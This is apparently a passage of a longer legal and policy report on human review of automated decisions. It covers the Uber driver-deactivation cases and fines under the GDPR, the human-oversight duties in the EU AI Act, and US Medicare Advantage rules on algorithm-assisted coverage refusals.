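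Uber did not fully comply with the order. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had given two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, further information only about the human review, which the court of appeal had already discounted. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had disclosed nothing about the automated part of the decisions and was still arguing that they were not automated.

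By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days of delay. The judge refused to cap the amount and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an insight into its business and revenue model. The penalties were for disobeying the order to explain itself, so Uber would have owed none if it had disclosed the factors and weights on time, no matter how superficial the original reviews had been.

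### The fine of August 2026

The AP's case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, acted for 171 Uber drivers who had no part in the Amsterdam lawsuit. It complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in June 2020 and added to its complaint in September 2021. The GDPR made the AP responsible for the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the AP opened its investigation in April 2021, according to A&L Goodbody's *290m fine imposed on Uber by Dutch data protection watchdog*.

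The complaint led to three fines. The AP fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). It announced the third fine, over automated deactivation, on 21 August 2026, more than five years after it started investigating and about six years after the complaint.

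Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically blocked a driver's account for a time when they flagged possible fraud or when the driver's customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that this breached Article 22, and that Uber also breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

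Some of the fraud signals involved judgements that a person might have made differently. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that the systems flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and for accepting trips they did not mean to complete. A driver may take a longer route because of an accident or because the passenger asked for it. A reviewer could have learned this by calling the driver before the block took effect.

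The AP fined Uber €825 million, a little under half the maximum of roughly €1.78 billion, which is 4 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Rijo notes that the AP's summary does not divide the fine between the two violations, so it is impossible to say how much was for the missing human review and how much for the missing information. The AP justified the amount by the seriousness of the violations. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States.

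Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and disputes the finding on low ratings. In Stanciuc's report, Uber said it had never automated a permanent deactivation. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a weaker statement, that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The difference matters to the appeal because the weaker statement would be consistent with the AP's account of what happened before 2022. Uber had appealed by 8 October 2026, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

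### A missing review and a symbolic one

The AP and the court of appeal examined different stages of Uber's process. A fraud signal could immediately block a driver's account, and the Kraków team became involved later, when Uber decided whether to close the account permanently. In cases of suspected fraud, the AP objected to the temporary block, while the drivers in Amsterdam objected to the permanent closure, for which Uber could at least point to two employees and a protocol.

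A genuine review at the later stage would not have remedied the earlier breach. Suppose the software blocks a driver on Friday evening, and on Monday an employee carefully reads her file, sees that she took a detour around an accident and restores her account. The driver has still lost a weekend's income through a decision no person made. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in announcing the fine.

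Uber's point about brief suspensions matters because a ten-minute block is unlikely to affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, while a block of several weeks could leave a driver unable to pay rent. The AP treated the loss of income during a block as a significant enough effect. A court hearing the appeal may want to know how long the blocks lasted and how many drivers they affected.

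The fine is weak evidence of how a regulator would deal with a nominal review. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, which an investigator can establish from the design of the system. If Uber had paid an employee to click "approve" before each block, the AP would have needed to find out what the employee looked at, how long each review took and whether the employee had ever refused a block. The court of appeal did face this problem, and resolved it by asking Uber for evidence, which Uber did not produce.

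The sums in the two cases reflect who brought each case and what they could ask for. The AP fined Uber €825 million, partly for having no reviewer, to punish several years of conduct across a whole platform. In the other case, a few individuals asked a court to make Uber explain itself. The reviewers' work looked symbolic, so the court ordered disclosure, and Uber incurred penalties of €584,000 when it disobeyed. Nothing in Article 22 prevents a regulator from imposing a fine similar to the AP's for a symbolic review if it can prove one, so adding a person who approves everything would not necessarily protect a company.

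Uber says that its policies now include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and the AP accepts that the violations have stopped. Showing that the new reviews are more than symbolic would take the kind of evidence that Uber failed to give the court in 2023.

### Pay and ride allocation

In other disputes, companies have run into difficulty because nobody reviewed the decisions at all. Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, automatically deducted money from drivers for rides its system classified as invalid. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that these deductions significantly affected drivers and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decisions. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

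The drivers had less success with Ola's systems for assigning trips and detecting irregularities, and with Uber's system for matching drivers to passengers. The district court was not convinced that these systems affected the drivers significantly enough. The court of appeal later largely granted the drivers' requests for information about matching, fare calculation and fraud scores.

WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has since brought a collective action over the same kinds of decision, claiming that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and choose who is offered each ride. The action covers people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, cites a preliminary estimate by the economic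 consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is the claimant's evidence, and no court has ruled on it.

Human review is poorly suited to setting fares and offering rides. An employee can read the file of a driver accused of fraud, but nobody could review every fare and ride offer in the time a passenger is willing to wait. If the court finds that these decisions significantly affect drivers, Uber will probably have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), such as necessity for a contract. WIE International argues that none of them applies. If the contract exception did apply, drivers could ask for human intervention, but a driver may not know which of several hundred fares to challenge.

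### Recruitment in 2027

The EDPB has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools that screen candidates, for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in the same year. They will look at candidates' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their right of access to information, according to *Automated Recruitment*, an article by the data protection software company Privacy Track.

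Participation is voluntary, and the authorities have not yet agreed on a common method. They may send employers a questionnaire or work from an audit guide. Each authority will also decide whether to gather facts, open new investigations or continue existing ones, so an employer's chance of a fine may depend on where it recruits.

An authority would learn more from records of what recruiters actually did with each recommendation than from a questionnaire, though a questionnaire would probably be easier. Uber, for example, could have answered truthfully that its protocols required two employees to investigate and agree, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted much the same answer in 2021.

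Recruitment software can also decide a candidate's outcome without recommending a rejection. Privacy Track gives the example of a tool that hides low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter sees only the top 50. If she reads those 50 applications carefully and often disagrees with the ranking, her records will look excellent. But no human will have reviewed the other 450 applications, and an inspector who examines only the applications she opened will miss them.

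## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the design and the use of high-risk AI systems. Design matters because a screening tool that hides low-ranked candidates limits which applications a recruiter can review. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers, who use the systems, to assign that oversight to suitable people. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

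An organisation can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, although it can sometimes avoid those under Article 22 of the GDPR that way. In May 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

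### What the provider must make possible

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a provider that sells a ranking tool as an aid to recruiters can foresee that some employers will reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

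The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a ranking tool might show the recruiter a random sample of low-ranked applications each day, or the provider might tell the employer to draw the sample itself. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so an employer can't easily claim not to have known about them.

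Article 14(4), in the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for faults. For instance, a recruiter should know whether the provider tested the ranking tool only on CVs in English.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They find it surprising that the Act names only this one, since overseers are probably prone to others. On a literal reading, an on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement, since the provider does not have to remove the bias or show that it is small.

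Another ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the tool gives a candidate 62 out of 100, the recruiter needs to know whether the score predicts how well he would do the job or compares him with the other applicants. She also needs some idea of what lowered the score.

The ability closest to what the GDPR guidelines cover is the ability to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter disregards a score if she decides from the CV alone. She overrides a recommendation by moving a candidate onto the shortlist, and reverses one by reinstating a candidate the system has rejected. The words "in any particular situation" suggest that the software should not limit her to a fixed number of overrides a week.

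Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. This matters most for systems that act on the physical world, such as an automatic insulin pump. A recruiter might stop a faulty ranking tool and send new applications to an unranked queue so that none are lost.

Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can reasonably give a doctor a faster way to stop an insulin pump than a recruiter has to stop a ranking tool. A provider might also argue that a detailed explanation of every score would be disproportionate. But the duty in paragraph 1 to make effective oversight possible has no such limit. The better reading is that a provider has some choice about the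 means of oversight but can't decide to do without it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A provider could design a system that decides by itself while a supervisor watches for unusual patterns and steps in when necessary. Such a system might comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions, in which case the deployer would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

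### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act requires people to check individual results from remote biometric identification, which identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For example, a shopping centre's cameras might match a visitor's face to a photograph of a known shoplifter. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door.

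The requirement that reviewers check each match separately matters as much as the number of reviewers. If one reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten false matches, adding a colleague who has the same error rate and judges independently reduces the figure to one in 100. If the colleague sees the first answer and always agrees with it, the figure stays at one in ten. Real pairs of reviewers would probably fall somewhere in between, because a blurred photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

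The system's logs must identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector can check whether two people took part and can question those named. In the Uber case, by contrast, the drivers did not know who had looked at their files.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the safeguard where mistakes are most serious. The waiver must be set out in law, so a police chief can't grant it on her own authority. Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match that a system made after the event, for example from recorded footage. A country that waives the second reviewer must therefore still keep some human judgement in those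 cases.

### What the deployer must add

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these words, nor does it mention time or freedom from penalty, two conditions a reviewer needs in order to disagree. But "support" can reasonably include enough time to do the job, and a recruiter has little practical authority if she loses her bonus for using it.

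Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not specifically require the logs to record what the reviewer did. An employer could therefore have a complete log of the tool's scores but no record of whether a reviewer disagreed with them.

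Some organisations seem to treat Article 26(2) as a matter of job titles. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that a recruiter has formal authority, but not her training or workload.

### A hiring tool with an override button

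Suppose a software company sells a tool that recommends which job applicants to reject. It shows the reasons for each score next to the applicant's CV, warns the recruiter about automation bias and includes an override button. In its instructions, the company tells employers to let recruiters use the button whenever they disagree with the tool.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that screens job applications and gives each recruiter 300 recommended rejections to check in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds for each. Every override requires a form that takes ten minutes and a manager's approval. A recruiter who thinks 30 of the recommendations are wrong would spend five hours on forms, which would leave 36 seconds to read each application. Her annual appraisal also counts overrides as errors. After a few weeks, she overrides only one or two recommendations a day.

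The provider has probably met its duty. It supplied a working override function and told employers how to use it, and it does not control their staffing or appraisals. The employer has probably breached Article 26(2). The recruiter lacks authority, because she can only ask a manager to change the result, and she lacks support, because she has no time to ask often. The employer has also breached Article 26(1) by ignoring the instructions for use.

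Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities "for the purpose of implementing the ...". An employer that relied on this freedom to defeat those measures would therefore have a weak argument. It would have a stronger one if it asked the recruiter for a one-line reason and had a manager check a sample of overrides afterwards, because her decision would stand and giving the reason would take her a few seconds.

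The provider would probably be in breach if the button recorded the recruiter's disagreement but left the candidate rejected. It might also be in breach if it had built the ten-minute form into the software and employers could not switch it off. An authority could then pursue the employer as well, since the employer would still be responsible for the workload and the appraisals.

Some employers will have the duties of both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation can become a provider by creating its own AI agent to sift CVs or by putting its brand on another company's high-risk system. It is then responsible for the design of the system's override controls.

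### What the AI omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. Its preamble gives two reasons: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were ready.

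The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The central deployer duty in Article 26(2) is also unchanged in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

A new Article 2(13) could narrow Article 14 for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law, such as medical device law, already gives equivalent or higher protection. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee a diagnostic system even if the manufacturer followed the oversight rules of medical device law instead of Article 14. This power does not extend to hiring, credit or benefits.

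The omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training, so the change matters more for those around them, such as the manager who interprets the override figures.

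### Possible oversight and effective oversight

The main scholarly criticism of Article 14 is that a provider can comply by making oversight possible, whether or not the oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier apply this criticism to automation bias. The bias occurs among the deployer's staff, but the provider must make them aware of it. Psychological research also traces the bias to motivation and working conditions, which the provider does not control.

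They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce the awareness duty. To prove that a recruiter relied too much on a tool, an authority needs to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody knows that. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same candidate without either being wrong. The problem is smaller for a housing benefit claim, because the rules usually determine the right answer.

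Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, could show awareness with a training video and a quiz, but to show that it had controlled the risk, it would need evidence that recruiters using the tool still noticed bad recommendations.

The Act's text offers a reply to critics of Article 14. Article 14(1) requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and under Article 14(2) oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. If tests showed that trained recruiters with enough time almost never caught a ranking tool's mistakes, the provider would struggle to argue that they could oversee it effectively, however many warnings it displayed. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to give reviewers authority and support, which covers much of what the critics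 find missing in Article 14.

The reply is persuasive about badly designed systems and overloaded staff, but weaker for a recruiter who has a good tool, proper training and plenty of time and still accepts every recommendation because it is easier. Her employer has assigned oversight to a suitable person, which is what Article 26(2) literally requires. An authority could argue that assigning oversight to someone who plainly never exercises it does not satisfy the article, or that the employer should have noticed the problem while monitoring the system. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rests on an explicit rule that the reviewer must review the recommendations.

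### How an inspector could test for it

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. Or researchers can observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the right recommendations.

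A checklist is cheap, but the employer with the ten-minute override form could pass it. An experiment would expose the problem, but specialists have to design and interpret it. Its results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

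In a guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, a system for awarding aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the error and enter the right amount. The mode would work only in a test environment, so that no real family receives the wrong amount. Deployers would use it before launch and again to train staff.

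This avoids some of the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the testers know which outputs are wrong. Its main limitation is that officials may be more alert in a test than in their normal work. A deployer could reduce the difference by giving them the usual number of cases in the usual time.

AESIA also favours human approval of each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is large. It considers later review less suitable because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. For the aid system, it expects a public official to validate every proposed amount, which is stricter than the text of Article 14. The system should record both its proposal and the official's final decision in each case. An inspector could then calculate the override rate and find officials who have never changed an amount.

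The guide is not legally binding. Its list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare includes manuals for the forced-error mode but not the results of the tests, so an organisation could prepare every document without disclosing that its officials missed most of the errors.

A European technical standard would carry more legal weight. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a requirement if it complies with a standard that covers the requirement and is referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The Spanish guide refers to a draft, prEN 18229-1, that then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight has since moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, and the May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

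The new draft's table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, is more specific than Article 14. It lists one section on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, and it treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. Other sections cover overloaded overseers, limits on the risk that remains when a provider relies on deployers' measures, and ways to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other. If the standard set a minimum score for the bias test, an authority could find that a system had failed. The standard would add much less if the provider only had to run some test and file the result.

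DIN took public comments on the draft in Germany until 7 October 2026. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards could skip the usual formal vote if this consultation stage went well. In that case, they would address the comments in the next version. Critics of the bias test may therefore see their corrections made only after providers have started to use the standard.

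The standard will help deployers less. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys a compliant tool gets no presumption that its own recruiters have enough authority or time.

The Commission could fill that gap with guidelines. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. The Commission planned to develop guidelines on those duties during 2026, among other guidelines, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It would be useful if they explained "necessary support" and gave an example of a workload that is too heavy.

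### Inspections and fines

National market surveillance authorities will enforce Articles 14 and 26. The term comes from product safety law, where these authorities check goods such as toys and lifts. The provider of a hiring tool assesses the tool's compliance itself before sale, so an authority may be the first outsider to examine the override function.

If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that its system meets the requirements, including Article 14. It must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that this documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Article 26 does not as explicitly require deployers to demonstrate compliance. They must cooperate with the authority and provide the logs they hold, but the authority may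 have to establish for itself that a recruiter lacked support. In the example above, it could do so from the override form, the appraisal rules and the daily caseload, without proving what she was thinking.

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches by providers of high-risk systems and for breaches of Article 26 by deployers. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The GDPR sets higher limits for breaches of its Article 22.

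Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A housing benefit office with a nominal review process might therefore face a fine in one country and only an order to change the process in another.

A separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover applies to organisations that give an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. An employer that tells an inspector it carries out a careful two-stage review, when its recruiters in fact approve rejections in batches, could therefore be fined for the false description as well as for the reviews themselves.

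### What a rejected applicant can do

Deployers of systems in the listed uses must tell people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them, even if a human takes the final decision. A rejected job applicant should therefore learn that the employer used a ranking tool. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not guarantee this.

Under Article 86 she can also ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be made "on the basis of" the system's output, according to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, so she can get an explanation without first proving that a human review was nominal.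 Having to prove this was the difficulty for the driver in Amsterdam whom Uber had interviewed.

A frank employer might tell a job applicant that its tool ranked her 214th and that recruiters opened only the top 50 applications, so she would know that nobody had read hers. If a less frank employer wrote that a recruiter had considered the ranking along with other factors, she would have no way to check. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not itself give people a right to a new decision or a human review.

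If the applicant doubts the explanation, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act* notes that anyone can do this, including a company, without showing a specific interest. A trade union or a recruiter who objects to the override form could therefore complain. But the authority has to consider complaints only in its general surveillance work, and Article 85 does not oblige it to rule on her case.

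The omnibus did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They are of little use against a nominal review before December 2027, because employers have no duties under Article 26 until then. Article 86 is less clear. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, but an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, which already includes hiring.

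The Act does not give individuals a right to sue for damages over poor oversight. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, the legislators reasoned that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI systems harm. The applicant could sue under the GDPR or discrimination law, and might use a breach of Article 26 as evidence that the employer was careless. National law would determine whether the breach could support a claim by itself.

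Consumer organisations can also enforce the Act through representative actions, because the Act adds itself to the list of EU laws that can be enforced this way. They could ask a court to stop a bank from using a credit-scoring system that has only nominal human oversight, and in some cases seek compensation for the people affected. A rejected job applicant would probably not benefit, since she was not dealing with the employer as a consumer.

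## Medicare's rule that private plans decide on the individual patient

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose a private plan, known as a Medicare Advantage plan, instead of the government-run programme, and about 33 million had done so in 2024. The government pays the plan a set monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health, so the plan keeps more money when its members use less care. Plans must spend at least 85 per cent of their premium income on care, which limits this incentive but does not remove it.

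Plans control spending partly through prior authorization, meaning they must approve certain care before they will pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that almost all members need it for some services, most commonly expensive ones such as hospital stays, nursing facility stays and chemotherapy. The plan checks medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the care requested. This can prevent useless treatment, but a plan can also save money by refusing care that would help the patient.

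### Who can refuse care, and on what grounds

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates these plans, has binding rules that restrict the grounds on which a plan can refuse care and require a health professional to review the refusal, whether or not the plan uses software. It has no equivalent of Article 14 of the AI Act. CMS adopted the current version of its rules in April 2023 in regulation CMS-4201-F, which has applied to coverage since 1 January 2024. CMS (2023) described the part on coverage criteria as clarifications.

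Section 422.101(b) of the Medicare regulations requires plans to follow the coverage rules of traditional Medicare, the government-run programme. If those rules do not fully settle when Medicare covers a treatment, a plan can write its own criteria, but it must base them on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical research. It must also publish the criteria, the evidence and its reasons. A doctor whose request is refused can therefore check whether the plan's stated ground for refusal appears in the rules or the published criteria.

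Section 422.101(c) of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*) requires a plan deciding on medical necessity to consider the permitted criteria, whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute, and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. The plan's medical director must take part where appropriate. A plan that applies the right criteria but ignores the clinical notes breaks this rule, even if it reaches the right decision.

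Under section 422.566(d), if a plan expects to refuse care wholly or partly as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer must know Medicare's coverage criteria and have expertise in the field of medicine relevant to the service. The text on FindLaw, a legal information website, also requires a current and unrestricted licence to practise. California's 2024 law on health insurers has a similar requirement.

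These rules let software approve a request by itself but not refuse one as medically unnecessary, so a human must review the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most. But the plan already expects to refuse by the time the reviewer sees the request, so she starts with an answer in front of her, like the caseworker whose housing benefit file arrives marked for refusal. Section 422.566(d) does not define a review, set a minimum time for it or protect a reviewer who disagrees.

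### The memo of February 2024

Plans asked CMS whether the new rules stopped them from using algorithms or AI to decide on coverage. CMS replied on 6 February 2024 in a memo to all Medicare Advantage organisations, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Plans can use software to assist with these decisions, but they are responsible for making sure that it complies with all the rules on coverage decisions. An algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage based on "a larger data set instead of" the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes.

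The words "instead of" matter because CMS does not object to software that learns from other patients, as predictive software normally does. Suppose an 82-year-old woman enters a skilled nursing facility after breaking her hip. Software compares her with thousands of earlier patients and predicts that she will stay 17 days. The plan can use the prediction to prepare, for example by finding a home nurse who is free from day 18.

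The plan can't stop paying on day 17 solely because of the prediction. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana, accusing them of doing this, and CMS uses a predicted length of stay as the main example in its memo. A plan can end coverage of such care only if the patient no longer meets the requirements for that level of care when the services end. To establish this, the plan must reassess her before it issues the notice of termination. If her wound has become infected and she still needs daily skilled nursing, the plan must keep paying, even if nine in ten similar patients had gone home by then.

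The prediction can still influence the outcome. An employee who knows that the software predicted discharge on day 17 may schedule the reassessment for day 16 and look mainly for signs that the patient is ready to leave. CMS does not forbid this, as long as the plan actually reassesses her.

If the plan ends coverage too early, the patient can file a fast appeal, in which the plan must prove that its decision is correct. The plan must explain specifically why she no longer needs the care or why Medicare no longer covers it, and which criteria it applied. She does not have to show that software made the decision or that the reviewer only signed it. She is therefore in a stronger position than the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, who had to contest the company's account of a review they had never seen.

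A plan also can't use an algorithm alone to refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to observation, a status for patients whom a hospital monitors without formally admitting them. Medicare usually covers an admission if the admitting physician expected the patient to need hospital care across two midnights. The plan can question whether that expectation was reasonable given the medical record, but if it was, CMS wants the plan to defer to the physician. A prediction that the patient would go home after one night is therefore not enough to justify refusing or downgrading the admission.

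The requirement to publish coverage criteria also limits how plans can use software. Published criteria stay the same until the plan changes them, so CMS does not allow plans to use AI to shift them over time. If software learned that hip patients who live with a relative leave the facility sooner, the plan could not use that as an unpublished reason to end coverage. CMS also tells plans to check, before they start using a tool, that it does not introduce or worsen bias.

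CMS also said in the memo that it had heard plans often refused to pay for hospital care already provided and called this a "payment" review instead of a decision on medical necessity. CMS rejected that description. If a plan expects to refuse payment because the care was unnecessary, a qualified professional must review the decision first. Otherwise a plan could have approved the care and then refused the bill without a clinician reading the file. A separate rule now generally stops plans from reversing a prior approval on grounds of medical necessity.

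### A rule about the basis of the decision

In the memo, CMS explained how it expected plans to comply with existing rules. It did not create new duties, and DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations* (2024) notes that much of the memo repeats earlier guidance. CMS can penalise a plan for breaching section 422.101(c), and the memo is good evidence of how the agency reads that section. But a plan can appeal against a fine and argue that the agency's reading is wrong.

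CMS also barely regulated the reviewer's working conditions. It did not forbid plans from setting targets for agreeing with the software or from penalising doctors who often disagree. A doctor as overloaded as the recruiter with 300 rejections to check in a day would still satisfy the express conditions of section 422.566(d) if she had the right licence and expertise. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an inspector could ask whether such a reviewer had enough authority and support, whereas a CMS auditor would mainly ask whether the refusals fit the patients' records.

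The auditor's question is often easier to answer. A second doctor can read the hip patient's notes and judge whether she still needed skilled nursing, without knowing what the first doctor was thinking or how long the review took. If the refusal was wrong, the patient can win even if the first review was careful. The weakness is that the hurried doctor's mistake stands if the patient does not appeal and no auditor picks her file.

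Newer software may also make the memo's central distinction less useful. A language model can read a patient's whole record, so a plan could say that the model's recommendation is based on her own history and not on a larger data set. A professional would still have to review every refusal based on medical necessity. Her protection would then depend more on how seriously the professional took that review, and the rules are least specific on that point.

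### Audits and penalties

CMS checks compliance through programme audits, which examine samples of a company's decisions. In the memo, CMS said that its routine audits in 2024 would test the new requirements and that it would add focused audits of plans not due for a routine one that year. Physicians working for CMS would read refused requests, and auditors would check whether the plans' reviewers had suitable expertise. If a plan fails, CMS can send a warning, require a corrective action plan, impose a fine or suspend the plan's marketing or enrolment.

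CMS carried out 39 audits that year, 20 of them focused, according to its *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*. (Part C is Medicare Advantage, and Part D covers prescription drugs.) The audited companies' plans covered 87.6 per cent of all Medicare Advantage members. CMS concluded that the companies generally followed Medicare's coverage criteria and had appropriate physicians oversee refusals. It warned against drawing conclusions about the plans' performance, because this was the first year of the new rules.

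The audits did find cases in which reviewers had overlooked clinical information indicating that the plan should approve the care. They also found that a "system logic error" had produced unintended refusals. CMS does not describe the error, which may have been an ordinary programming mistake. If those refusals concerned medical necessity, a professional should have caught them before they went out.

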